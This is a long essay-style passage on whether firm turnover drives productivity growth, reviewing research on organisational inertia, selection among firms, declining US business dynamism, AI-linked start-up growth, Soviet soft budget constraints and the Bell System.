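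Rising concentration, which economists often cite as further evidence that leaders have become entrenched, doesn't show that the same firms stay on top. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) found that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in 2018. These figures would be the same even if the membership of the top 1 per cent had changed every decade.

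The group of largest companies has changed over long periods. By mid-2025 the ten largest made up almost 40 per cent of the S&P 500's value, a share last seen in the mid-1960s. S&P Global's *In the shadows of giants* follows the ten largest companies of June 1965 and the companies that split off from them, 35 firms in all, over the next sixty years. All ten shrank to a much smaller share of the index, and three entered bankruptcy.

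This is compatible with Bessen's finding. A leader with only a one in ten chance of losing its position in any four-year period would have about a one in five chance of holding it for sixty years. So today's leaders may be safer than those of the 1990s but still unlikely to lead in 2085.

### What shorter stays would say about improvement

Even if better data showed a steady fall in tenure, the economy might not be improving any faster. Only 17 of the companies on *Fortune*'s 1955 list of the largest were still on it in 2020, according to an opinion article in Mind Matters (2021). The article argues that new technology caused little or none of this turnover, and that productivity growth slowed over the same decades.

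A company's place in the S&P 500 depends partly on its market value and partly on the discretion of a committee, which in June 2025 passed over 27 companies that met its criteria. Market value reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, so a manufacturer that becomes 3 per cent more productive every year can drop out because investors have come to expect more from software firms. Replacements don't necessarily do better than the firms they replace. Mauboussin and his colleagues calculated that investors who bought the stocks the committee removed and bet against the ones it added would have earned more than the market. That result concerns share prices. The new members may well have been more productive, but index membership doesn't show whether they were.

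Even when every new leader takes over through a real innovation, growth depends on how large the innovations are as well as how often they arrive. In the example from Aghion and Howitt's model, leaders lasted ten years on average and growth was 1.8 per cent a year. If innovations came twice as often but each raised productivity by 5 per cent instead of 20, leaders would last half as long and growth would fall to 1 per cent.

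## Why old firms stop adapting, and how new ones inherit what they learned

Death rates can't show whether age makes firms rigid, so sociologists and management researchers have studied what old firms do. They have found several reasons why old firms struggle to renew themselves, but much less evidence that they can't.

### Why reliable firms are hard to change

In the 1970s, most people who studied organisations assumed that managers notice when conditions change and adapt their organisations in response. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the pressures against change inside organisations were so strong that researchers should look to competition and selection, with some organisations dying out and others taking their place.

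In 1984 Hannan and Freeman explained why organisations resist change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service and kept spare aircraft for the purpose. On 12 June 1961 it flew an extra plane for one passenger. The flight lost money, but the publicity more than made up for it. To keep such a promise for years, an airline needs fixed routines and clear lines of authority, and its staff come to depend on both for their jobs and status. Reliable organisations therefore tend to survive, but also to resist change. Hannan and Freeman call this structural inertia, the tendency of organisations to change more slowly than their surroundings.

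Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, lines of authority, main technology and kinds of customer, and to grow with age and size. A firm that reorganises its core gives up the routines that made it reliable, so for a while it is nearly as likely to fail as a new firm. If this is right, an old firm whose market changes may die whether it stays as it is or tries to change.

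Old organisations could also be more rigid than young ones without any of them having grown more rigid. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved in a formal model that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisations join, because the flexible ones die sooner and the rigid ones make up more of those that remain.

A firm can also become less able to change as it gets better at its work. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a competency trap, in which a firm gets good results from an inferior method it has practised, and so never practises a better one long enough to benefit. The classic evidence that practice matters came from aircraft makers, whose labour per airframe fell steadily as they built more. Suppose the first unit costs 100 by an old method and 80 by a new one, and that with either method the cost falls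 by a fifth every time total output doubles. A firm that has made 1,024 units by the old method now pays about 11 for each. It would need to make about 512 units by the new method to match that, and after a trial of ten units the new method would still look more than three times as expensive. A newcomer with no experience compares 100 with 80 and picks the new method. The trap is weaker when the improvement is large. If the first unit by the new method cost 20, the old firm would match its current cost after seven units. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March pointed out that experimenting has a drawback too, because it slows a firm's progress with the methods it already uses.

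In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen argued that sensible management can have the same effect. New products often start out worse by the standards of a firm's best customers. Christensen recounts that engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives, had built working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more storage, not a smaller drive. Sales forecasts came out low, and the managers shelved the project. Newcomers sold small drives to makers of portable computers, improved them, and then took the desktop market as well. On this account, Seagate's managers went wrong by listening to their customers and putting money where they expected the highest profits. Igami, however, attributed most of the incumbents' delay to cannibalisation, which leaves less room for Christensen's explanation.

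### A test on American airlines

Kelly and Amburgey tested whether firms change when their environment does, and whether changing causes them to fail. They followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. For forty years a federal board had decided which airlines could operate and what fares they could charge. Congress ended this system on 24 October 1978, so the researchers had an exact date for the change in the industry's environment.

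The researchers looked for four kinds of change in airlines' strategies: adding a kind of traffic, such as cargo at a passenger airline; cutting back from several kinds of traffic to one; buying other businesses; and selling businesses. They found 89 such changes and estimated how deregulation, age, size and earlier changes had affected the chance of each kind.

After deregulation, airlines became less likely to make three of the four kinds of change. When the researchers accounted for each airline's earlier changes, the drop remained clear only for buying and selling other businesses. They counted this against Hannan and Freeman's theory because they had expected an upheaval to force firms to change. A defender of the theory could reply that changing less during an upheaval is an extreme form of inertia. The categories also miss the substantial changes airlines made to their fares and routes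 after 1978 without becoming a different kind of business.

The results on age only partly supported the theory. Older airlines were less likely than younger ones to cut back to one kind of traffic or to buy other businesses, but age made no clear difference to the other two kinds of change. An airline that had made a certain change before was more likely to make it again, and usually less likely to make a different one. Changes such as diversifying seem to have become routines themselves.

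Sixty-two of the airlines failed, counting those that another airline absorbed. None of the four kinds of change had a statistically significant effect on the risk of failure. The estimated risk was higher after selling off businesses, but there were only ten such cases, so a real increase could have gone undetected.

Kelly and Amburgey also reviewed earlier studies, and together the results are mixed. A dash means that their review gives no result.

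| Organisations | Chance of core change as they aged | Kinds of core change that raised the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary organisations in Toronto | rose | 2 of 4 |
| Day-care centres in Toronto | rose | – |
| Savings and loan associations in California | – | 3 of 8 |
| American airlines | fell for 2 of 4 kinds | 0 of 4 |

Only five of the sixteen kinds of change made failure more likely, so the claim that reorganising is generally dangerous looks too strong. Even these counts may mislead, because firms choose when to reorganise. Some may do it as a last resort, which would make change look more dangerous than it is, while others may do it because they have enough money to survive mistakes, which would make it look safer.

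Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart (2000) studied semiconductor and biotechnology companies and found that older firms patented more than younger ones, but their inventions lagged further behind the latest developments in the field. Researchers who later used patent citations to map firms' positions relative to one another found that older firms changed position more slowly. So as firms age, they seem to keep inventing, but mostly close to what they already know.

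### Hanson's claim that adaptation causes decay

Robin Hanson argues much more broadly that complex systems usually decay, and that adapting causes the decay. A chair decays because its wood does, and its owner can replace a broken leg. Cars and buildings can last almost indefinitely if somebody pays to replace their parts. But when a firm or a computer program adapts to new conditions, the changes seldom form a separate part that somebody could later remove. Each change depends on earlier ones, and later ones will depend on it. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs and a hundred parts have 4,950, so after enough adaptations nobody can be sure what a further change will break.

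Programmers call this rot. They can slow it by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Hanson says that the programmers who claim to have stopped rot altogether have mostly worked on small programs in stable conditions, or have spent enormous effort on redesign. His other examples include ageing animals, empires, legal systems, machine-learning systems that struggle to learn a second field, and human brains, which become better at using what they know and worse at solving unfamiliar problems. He has also asked whether a world government would rot.

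These examples may not have a common cause. Animals age partly because natural selection hardly acts on harm that comes after they reproduce, and nothing similar applies to a legal system. Hanson describes a pattern but does not measure it, and he says he knows of no data on whether cities, nations or languages age.

Hanson does recognise one clear exception. Some generalist species have kept adapting over immense periods, even though every animal in them grows old and dies. If every species lost some of its ability to adapt each time it adapted, life would have run out of adaptability long ago. Species that specialise in one environment do seem to die out more easily. Hanson doubts that evolution has found a way to prevent decay that takes few resources, because then individual animals would presumably have it too. He thinks it more likely that preventing decay takes a lot of resources,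 and that the species alive today descend from those that devoted resources to it. One of his readers wondered how anyone could test this against the possibility that the surviving species were lucky. A specialist may die out because the nearest workable alternative is too far away, even if its genes have lost none of their ability to change.

Another reader objected that Hanson had confused the decay of an ageing body with an ageing firm's failure to change when its surroundings do. A typewriter factory that made typewriters as well in 1990 as it did in 1960 would not have decayed. Hanson replied that he meant a third problem, in which repeated attempts to adapt make a system fragile.

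The objection matters because falling behind and decaying call for different evidence. If old firms merely fall behind, they should still do their old tasks as well as ever. If they decay in Hanson's sense, an old firm should do worse than a new one with the same money and the same new task. The disk-drive industry comes close to this second comparison, and it doesn't clearly support Hanson. On one reading of Igami's estimates, the established makers could adopt the new drives for less than half of what it cost newcomers. The patent studies support him a little more, but they can't show whether firms stay close to what they know because they have decayed or because doing so is more profitable.

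A third reader, who works with yeast, suggested why new things so often beat repaired ones. Suppose a system overhauls itself twenty times, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time. The chance that all twenty overhauls succeed is only 12 per cent. Now suppose it instead makes four copies of itself in each round, each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and one sound copy is enough to continue. The line then has a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds. Repair looks better if a system can undo a failed overhaul, as a firm sometimes can. The advantage of copying also depends on the system being able to copy itself faithfully, and it is doubtful whether firms can.

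### Whether firms evolve

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives an exact account of how selection changes a population. In its simplest form it is

*Δz̄ = cov(w, z)*.

Here *z* is a characteristic, such as a bakery's output per hour, and *Δz̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, *w*, is the number of successors an individual leaves, divided by the average number. The covariance, cov, is large when individuals with a high *z* leave many more successors than the rest. This form assumes that successors are just like the individuals they came from. If they aren't, the equation needs another term, *E(wΔz)*, for the average difference between them, with more weight given to individuals that leave many successors.

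Suppose a region has ten bakeries. Five make 80 loaves an hour and five make 120, so the average is 100. The five weaker ones close without successors, and two new bakeries replace each of the other five. The covariance between output and number of successors is 20. If the new bakeries copy their parents perfectly, the average rises to 120. If they keep only a quarter of their parents' lead over the old average, the second term, which here is the loss from imperfect copying, is minus 15 and the average rises to only 105. Without further selection, the lead shrinks to 1.25 loaves in the next generation and to about 0.3, almost nothing, in the one after that.

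The Price equation is closely related to the method that Foster and colleagues applied to census records. If fitness means growth in market share and no new firms enter, the covariance equals the sum of their between and exit terms, and the correction equals the sum of their within and cross terms. But the Price equation can't include a new firm until someone specifies which earlier firm it descends from, and statistical offices don't usually record that.

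In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that markets select among firms but firms do not evolve. Badly run companies go bankrupt, so the survivors are better than a random sample. Stars are selected in a similar way, since those that burn out quickly are less likely to still exist today. But we wouldn't expect later stars to burn longer as a result, because new stars don't copy old ones. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and it can't copy them when it founds a subsidiary. DNA, by comparison, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters each generation, so a useful gene can spread over hundreds of generations and another can then build on it.

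Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which selection can build complex features. His main objection concerns heritability, or how closely successors resemble those they come from. The right-hand column applies each condition to firms.

| Condition | Do firms meet it? |
|---|---|
| They replicate | Rarely, through spin-offs and new branches |
| They differ substantially | Yes |
| They differ substantially in how many successors they leave | Probably, since many leave none |
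| Their characteristics stay correlated with the number of successors | Weakly, because markets and technology keep changing |
| Successors resemble them closely, over many generations | No |
| New ones often make up a significant share of the population | Yes |
| All of this lasts for many generations | No |

By a rough calculation, selection among firms could have achieved little even with perfect copying. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, enough to pick one half of a set. If half the firms die in each generation, selection supplies at most one bit per generation, so ten generations supply at most ten bits, enough to pick one design out of 1,024. Yudkowsky thought that a company's complex features take hundreds of bits to specify, and a list of a hundred yes-or-no policies already takes a hundred. Even if nine-tenths of the firms died in each generation, selection would supply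 only 3.3 bits per generation. Real firms also copy one another badly, so the gains fade. Yudkowsky reckoned that if companies no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, no more than four generations of selection can add up.

He concluded that the complex features of firms come mostly from human intelligence. In biology, mutations are random and selection produces nearly all of the design, whereas in business people supply whole designs and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information by eliminating some of them.

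Those few bits may still matter a great deal for growth. If the quality of business ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,024 will typically be more than three standard deviations above average. Selection could pick the best supermarket among many that people had designed, though it could not have invented the supermarket. So turnover could account for a large part of past growth even if Yudkowsky's argument is right, but his argument counts against the idea that turnover creates the improvements it spreads.

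### Bankruptcy as a backstop

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen similarly observes that some companies are far more efficient than others for decades, yet the best ones don't copy themselves and take over one industry after another. He argues that if firms could reproduce as bacteria do, the descendants of a single outstanding company might by now run the whole economy. But a spin-off may lack whatever made its parent good, and a company may itself change as founders retire and staff leave.

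Branwen asks what a firm could learn if its only feedback were whether it went bankrupt. Its staff would make millions or billions of decisions and, at the end, get one bit of information about all of them. They couldn't tell whether the firm died because it hired the wrong accountant, spent too little on research or was unlucky. With enough firms, good decisions would be more common among the survivors, but this is an extremely slow and expensive way to learn.

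Managers therefore rely on faster methods, such as sales forecasts, performance targets and their own judgement. They can learn something from these every day, but they can also be misled. A chain that rewards store managers for cutting wage costs will see those costs fall while customers, tired of queues, go elsewhere. Levitt and March describe a related problem, superstitious learning. If a company does well regardless of what its managers do, perhaps because its market is booming, they learn to repeat whatever they happened to be doing and become confident for no good reason.

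Branwen treats the two kinds of learning as nested. A firm learns quickly but may pursue the wrong goal, and bankruptcy, which is slower but hard to dispute, removes firms whose internal learning has gone badly wrong. He sees the same arrangement in animals. Their brains learn within a lifetime, and natural selection removes animals that have learned to want the wrong things. *From Firms to Computation* (Harre, 2025) uses the same idea of nested levels in a Price equation where selection acts on several levels of organisation at once.

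This is a good reason to want some outside test, though bankruptcy is a cruder one than Branwen's account suggests. Far more listed companies disappear through mergers than through bankruptcy, and a buyer may want a company because it is excellent. Firms also get truthful feedback without going bankrupt. A supermarket, for example, can see every day, shelf by shelf, what customers spend their own money on. The limit of one bit applies to a population that learns only from the deaths of its members. Because firms can also learn from their sales, bankruptcy is needed mainly when managers ignore losses, or when lenders or governments cover them.

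### Knowledge that leaves the firm

Industries improve more than we would expect if firms barely inherit from one another and little is learned from bankruptcy. This is partly because knowledge can pass between firms without any firm reproducing. Levitt and March list several routes, including imitation, education, mergers and people who change jobs. Routines can outlast the staff who developed them, and people who never had the experience behind a routine can still learn it.

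Some theorists therefore look for inheritance in the knowledge instead of the firm. Denise Dollimore, replying to critics who deny that Darwinian principles apply to organisations, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, which face the environment. On this view, a firm can be an interactor without copying itself, provided that the knowledge inside it spreads. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to firms as units of evolution, but how faithfully the knowledge spreads still has to be measured.

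Firms can pass on what they learned through spin-offs, which here means companies started by employees who left an existing firm in the same industry. The economist Steven Klepper traced the backgrounds of the more than 700 companies that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966, and roughly a fifth were spin-offs. Those that came from leading car makers tended to last longer than those from weaker ones. Ransom Olds, for example, left the successful company that carried his name and founded Reo. Klepper argued that Detroit became the centre of the industry largely because a few successful early firms there led to so many capable spin-offs.

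Rajshree Agarwal and three colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern among disk-drive makers. The more capable a firm was when employees left to start a spin-off, the more the spin-off knew at the start and the better its chances of survival. Firms that were strong in both technology and opening up new markets had fewer spin-offs than those strong in only one, perhaps because employees have less reason to leave a firm that can both invent a product and sell it.

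Yudkowsky's claim that a company's offspring resemble it too little needs qualifying, because there is clearly some resemblance after one generation. But the studies don't prove that the resemblance comes from what the founders learned at the parent firm. Good firms hire talented people, who might have founded good companies anyway. The studies also don't show that the advantage lasts over many generations, as cumulative selection would require.

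Klepper thought that many spin-offs begin when managers reject an idea that their employees want to pursue. In a well-known case from the disk-drive industry, Seagate shelved its 3.5-inch drive, and former employees of Seagate and MiniScribe, another established maker, then founded Conner Peripherals, which became one of the most successful sellers of small drives. The founders took their engineering knowledge with them but left behind Seagate's customers, sales forecasts and need to protect its existing products. A spin-off can thus inherit much of what an old firm has learned without the constraints that keep the old firm from using it.

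Technical knowledge also spreads between firms without anyone founding a company. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals generally learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. They learned from engineers who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, from patents, and from taking products apart. Firms can therefore improve by adopting what their competitors invent.

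Methods of management spread much more slowly. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers telephone managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and score each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracked production and rewarded good work. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable and more likely to survive, yet many firms scored badly on publicly known practices. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak and where family firms had passed to the eldest son.

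These correlations don't show that management caused the difference, so Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with textile firms in India. Consultants spent months helping some plants introduce standard practices such as recording defects and controlling stock, while other plants received only a short assessment. Productivity in the plants that got the full help rose 17 per cent in the first year. Many owners had not heard of these practices or had not believed they would be profitable.

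Nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left, but they were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. Many of the practices had spread to other plants with the same owner, but few to other firms in the study. This difference may help explain why large chains could replace so many independent shops in American retailing.

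Slow imitation also helps explain why it matters that weak firms close. If every bakery could copy the best one within a week, the weak ones would catch up and nobody would gain much from their closing. They don't catch up, so better methods spread partly because the firms that use them take customers and staff from the firms that don't. The worse an industry's firms are at copying each other, the more the industry needs weak firms to close.

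## What happens when turnover slows or one firm dominates

No country has run an experiment that banned firms from opening and closing to test the effect on productivity. But Americans have started fewer firms since about 1980, Soviet planners hardly ever let a factory close, and one company ran most of America's telephones for most of the twentieth century. If improvement stops when firms aren't replaced, it should have faltered in all three cases.

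### Fewer American start-ups

Business dynamism is economists' term for the rate at which firms open and close and jobs move between them. In *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) measured it with Census Bureau records of private nonfarm employers in the US. They counted a firm as a start-up only if all its workplaces were new, so a new branch of an old chain did not qualify. Young firms in the table are those up to about five years old.

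| Measure (%) | Late 1980s | Just before the 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|
| New firms as a share of all firms | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Jobs created in a year, as a share of all jobs | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Jobs destroyed in a year, as a share of all jobs | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Young firms' share of all jobs | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Young firms' share of new jobs | 39 | 33 |

The start-up rate fell below 8 per cent in the recession. The decline reached every major sector, and it happened even though Americans were moving from factory work into shops and services, where jobs come and go faster. Without that shift, the fall in job creation would have been about a fifth larger.

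For about twenty years, the US start-up rate fell while productivity growth sped up. In Garcia-Macia and colleagues' figures, productivity grew faster in 1993–2003 than in the decade before and slowed only after that.

Before 2000, the decline in American business turnover was mostly in retailing and services, according to *Declining Business Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2016). As national chains spread, single-shop firms' share of American retail activity fell from 60 per cent in 1967 to 39 per cent in 1997. A chain's shops close less often than independent ones, so turnover fell because retailing had improved. In high technology, start-ups and the movement of jobs between firms increased until 2000.

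After 2000, turnover slowed in high technology too, and the economy produced fewer young firms that grew very fast. Job movement can slow because firms have become more alike, so workers gain less by moving, or because the better firms have become slower to expand. Decker and colleagues found that the productivity gap between the best and worst firms in an industry had widened, which rules out the first reason. They also found that the link between a firm's productivity and its hiring had weakened. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) estimates that young high-technology firms respond to a productivity advantage only half to two-thirds as strongly as they did at the peak in the 1990s. At that rate, a young firm that would once have hired 30 people because of a better method would now hire 15 to 20.

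They calculate that the drop in gains from moving workers is large enough to account for the productivity slowdown between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, but they call their evidence of a drag on productivity suggestive. Hsieh and Klenow doubt that moving workers between firms ever contributed much, so they would attribute the slowdown to something else.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues' shares give a separate rough estimate. New firms contributed 0.54 percentage points of productivity growth a year in 1983–93, 0.53 in 1993–2003 and 0.27 in 2003–13. Between the last two decades, growth fell by 0.98 points and new firms' contribution fell by 0.26, about a quarter of the slowdown. Compared with 1983–93, before the computer boom, growth in 2003–13 was only 0.34 points lower, and new firms' contribution was 0.27 lower, more than three-quarters of the slowdown. Neither figure is proof that fewer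 start-ups caused slower growth, because Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer new firms' contribution partly from how many people they employ. When young firms employ fewer people, the estimated contribution falls almost automatically.

American total factor productivity still grew by more than 1 per cent a year in 2003–13. The American record is evidence about whether less replacement slows improvement, but it can't show what would happen with no replacement, because Americans founded hundreds of thousands of firms even in the worst years.

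### Whether low turnover is a cause or a symptom

The number of firms tends to grow with the number of workers, because the average size of firms changes slowly. If 9 per cent of firms close each year and the workforce grows by 2.5 per cent, as America's did in the 1970s, new firms must equal about 11.5 per cent of the total. If the workforce grows by only 0.5 per cent, 9.5 per cent is enough. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin attributed much of the fall in start-ups to slower growth in the labour force, and Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania independently reached a similar conclusion. The effect builds up because young firms close more often than old ones, so an economy with fewer young firms has fewer closures to replace.

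If slower growth in the workforce is the main cause of the low start-up rate, output per worker need not suffer, because a country with fewer new workers needs fewer new firms. Slower population growth might also mean fewer inventors, and then turnover and productivity growth would fall together without either causing the other. But a shortage of new workers doesn't explain why a productive young firm hires less than a similar firm did in 1995, or why weak firms have fallen further behind strong ones.

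*What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2019) attributes the fall in dynamism to a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. It starts from the step-by-step model behind the inverted U, in which firms innovate hardest when they are level with a rival. Suppose that each year a leader pulls away in 10 per cent of the industries where firms are level, while followers catch up by copying in 10 per cent of the others. In the long run, half of all industries will have level firms. If copying falls to 5 per cent a year, only a third will. Followers far behind give up, leaders with no close rival innovate less, and people who might have started a firm see less chance of success. In its summary of this research, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago attributes at least half of the fall in dynamism to slower diffusion.

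Akcigit and Ates also found that patents had become more concentrated in the firms that already held the most, and that the kinds of patent had changed, especially after 2000. They interpret this as leaders using patents to stop others from learning. Other explanations could also fit, such as inventions that need a large firm's data or equipment. If slower diffusion of knowledge is the cause, it largely explains both low turnover and slow growth. But low turnover also slows growth somewhat, because a leader that no longer expects a challenge has less reason to innovate.

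Turnover matters most if the leaders' advantage lies in their costs. In *A theory of falling growth and rising rents* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues assume that some firms are permanently more efficient, in ways that others can't easily copy, and that information technology made it cheaper for those firms to run many product lines. The efficient firms spread into new markets, and productivity rises for a while because they now produce a larger share of output. Then the reward for innovation shrinks. A firm whose product is 20 per cent better than its rival's can charge up to 20 per cent above cost if the two have the same costs, but only 8 per cent above cost if the rival's costs are 10 per cent lower. As efficient firms spread, an innovator is more likely to face one of them, so fewer firms try to innovate and long-run growth falls.

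Maarten De Ridder's 2024 paper on software and other intangible investments describes a similar mechanism. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to reuse, so a firm that has invested heavily in it can undercut a challenger whose product is better. Both theories predict a burst of growth, then a slump because would-be challengers stop trying. American growth roughly followed this pattern between the mid-1990s and the 2010s. Both theories also fit James Bessen's finding that industry leaders became harder to displace as they invested in software.

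The American case thus gives moderate support to the idea that growth slows when new firms replace old ones less often. The main confounder is that the computer boom ended in the mid-2000s, soon after high-technology start-ups began to decline. Productivity growth also slowed in western Europe and Japan at about that time, which makes a purely American cause less likely.

### The rise in new businesses since 2020

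The decline in start-ups then partly reversed. New firms made up 8.9 per cent of all American firms in 2021, the highest share since the 2007–09 recession, according to Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. That was still well below the 12 per cent of the late 1980s. Applications to start a business have risen again since early 2025, and the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, expects openings to follow, because the two have moved together in the past.

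The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reported 534,947 business applications in September 2026 and projected that only about 29,000 of them, roughly one in eighteen, would become businesses with a payroll within a year. Nasdaq's economists found that applications from one-person firms had risen by more than 20 per cent since early 2025 and linked the rise to AI, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026).

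Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, tested that link by scoring 19 sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. He then measured the change in applications between October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and March 2026. Applications rose by 46 per cent in professional services and 7 per cent in construction. Applications in exposed and unexposed sectors had moved together before ChatGPT, but from May 2024 the exposed sectors were ahead in every month, by a growing margin. However, finance, the most exposed of the 19, gained only 7 per cent. Applications from people who planned to pay wages fell overall, though they held up better in exposed sectors. The pattern is also weaker when he divides the economy into 83 sectors and gives each the same weight.

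*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compared industries before and after ChatGPT's release, measuring their exposure to AI by the tasks people did with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Start-ups increased by 20 per cent more in the highly exposed industries. The new firms were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise employment in new firms by 7 per cent. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas that had more AI expertise before ChatGPT with those that had less. Areas with more expertise saw a surge in small new firms, equal to 6 per cent of all new firms in the country, while fewer large firms entered.

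Money worries may explain some of the American rise. Pringle (2026) links record company registrations in the spring of 2026 to families struggling to pay their bills, and a side business that tops up a salary, such as dog walking, is unlikely to displace existing firms. Bena and colleagues found little sign of such pressure among the founders they could trace, who had left companies that were hiring and did not seem to have taken pay cuts. Their founder data come from technology-minded start-ups, however, so the two accounts may describe different people.

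Established firms have also gained from AI, particularly at first. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) tracked AI adoption by listed companies through job advertisements asking for AI skills. In 2010–18, when an industry's share of such advertisements rose by one standard deviation more than average, its largest firm gained about 8 more percentage points of the industry's sales. In 2019–25 the difference was 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. They explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first and pull ahead, then the cost falls and smaller firms catch up. Concentration in the model peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. They estimate that about 18 per cent of American firms do, so they expect concentration to fall from now on. However, profit margins rose with AI use throughout,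 and the paper is an incomplete draft.

Firms that make AI are in a different position from firms that use it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds that sales tend to be more concentrated in industries where a few firms do most of the AI invention. It also finds many AI start-ups, which large incumbents often buy.

Based on evidence up to late 2026, generative AI has helped small firms enter, while its benefit to large incumbents has become harder to detect in sales figures. None of these studies measures whether the newcomers are more productive than the firms around them or take customers from them. If turnover drives growth, the surge in new firms should raise productivity over the next decade, but AI will also change productivity inside existing firms, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

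### Factories that could not fail

In the planned economies of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, the state owned nearly every large firm, and losing money almost never forced a firm to close. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai explained that managers in this position had a soft budget constraint, meaning they expected somebody else, usually the state, to cover losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or higher official prices. A firm with a hard budget constraint must cover its costs from what it sells. Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that a firm's profit before state intervention was a poor predictor of its final profit, because the government took from successful firms and gave to failing ones.

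Expecting a rescue matters more than the rescue itself. A manager who can't go bankrupt gains little by cutting costs and a good deal by asking for more machines and workers. Threats to stop helping don't work, as Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995. Suppose the state has spent 100 on a factory that needs another 60 to finish and will then produce goods worth 80. A sensible planner pays the 60 to get the 80, although the factory loses 80 overall. Managers know this in advance, so they propose bad projects.

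Soviet firms almost never closed, but the economy still improved for two decades. In the estimates that Gur Ofer surveyed in 1987, total factor productivity rose by roughly 1.5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, stopped rising in the early 1970s, and then fell slightly. Western estimates put economic growth at between 5 and 6 per cent a year in the 1950s and about 2 per cent in the early 1980s.

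Economists disagree about whether Soviet productivity growth really stopped. The usual calculation assumes that a factory can fairly easily use more machines in place of workers. But if each lathe needs its own operator, a second lathe without a second operator adds nothing, and the waste appears in the calculation as a fall in productivity. Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1970. In 1995 William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that, if machines can't easily replace workers, the Soviet slowdown came from adding machines faster than workers, and productivity growth had not declined. They also found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested and how well it educated its people.

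Robert Allen's economic history of the Soviet Union, *Farm to Factory* (2003), bears most directly on replacement. Allen argued that once the countryside ran out of spare workers in the 1960s, planners should have closed old plants and moved their workers into new ones. Instead, they spent heavily on re-equipping the old plants, with little gain, and put enormous sums into oil and minerals in Siberia. American steelmakers got much better results from re-equipping old mills, but they also had competitors and closed many plants.

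The Soviet Union differed from a market economy in many other ways. Private citizens couldn't start a factory, foreign goods hardly competed with domestic ones, and prices did not reflect what customers wanted. Joseph Berliner, who studied innovation in Soviet industry in the 1970s, found that managers earned bonuses for meeting the current year's output target. Installing a new machine stopped production, and if the machine worked, the planners raised the next target. Managers would have behaved differently if they could have kept the gains from a better method, even if they never feared closure.

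In the 1980s China closed very few state firms, but it let managers keep more of their firms' profits and pay bonuses, and it allowed rural enterprises to compete with these firms. Theodore Groves and three colleagues surveyed several hundred state firms over the decade and found that those with more freedom paid more in bonuses and became more productive. State firms could improve without the threat of closure once their managers had something to gain, although the new rural competitors may also have pushed them.

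The Soviet case comes closest to supporting the claim that improvement stops without replacement. The main difficulty is that central planning removed rivals, useful prices and most rewards for innovation as well as bankruptcy, so the effect of removing bankruptcy alone is hard to isolate. The case is also weak evidence about replacement by better designs, since planners could build new factories and often did.

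### The telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century AT&T, also known as the Bell System, provided over four-fifths of American telephone service. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and from 1925 ran Bell Laboratories. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. Claude Shannon founded information theory there in 1948. Laurits Christensen and colleagues estimated that the Bell System's total factor productivity grew by around 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, faster than in American business as a whole.

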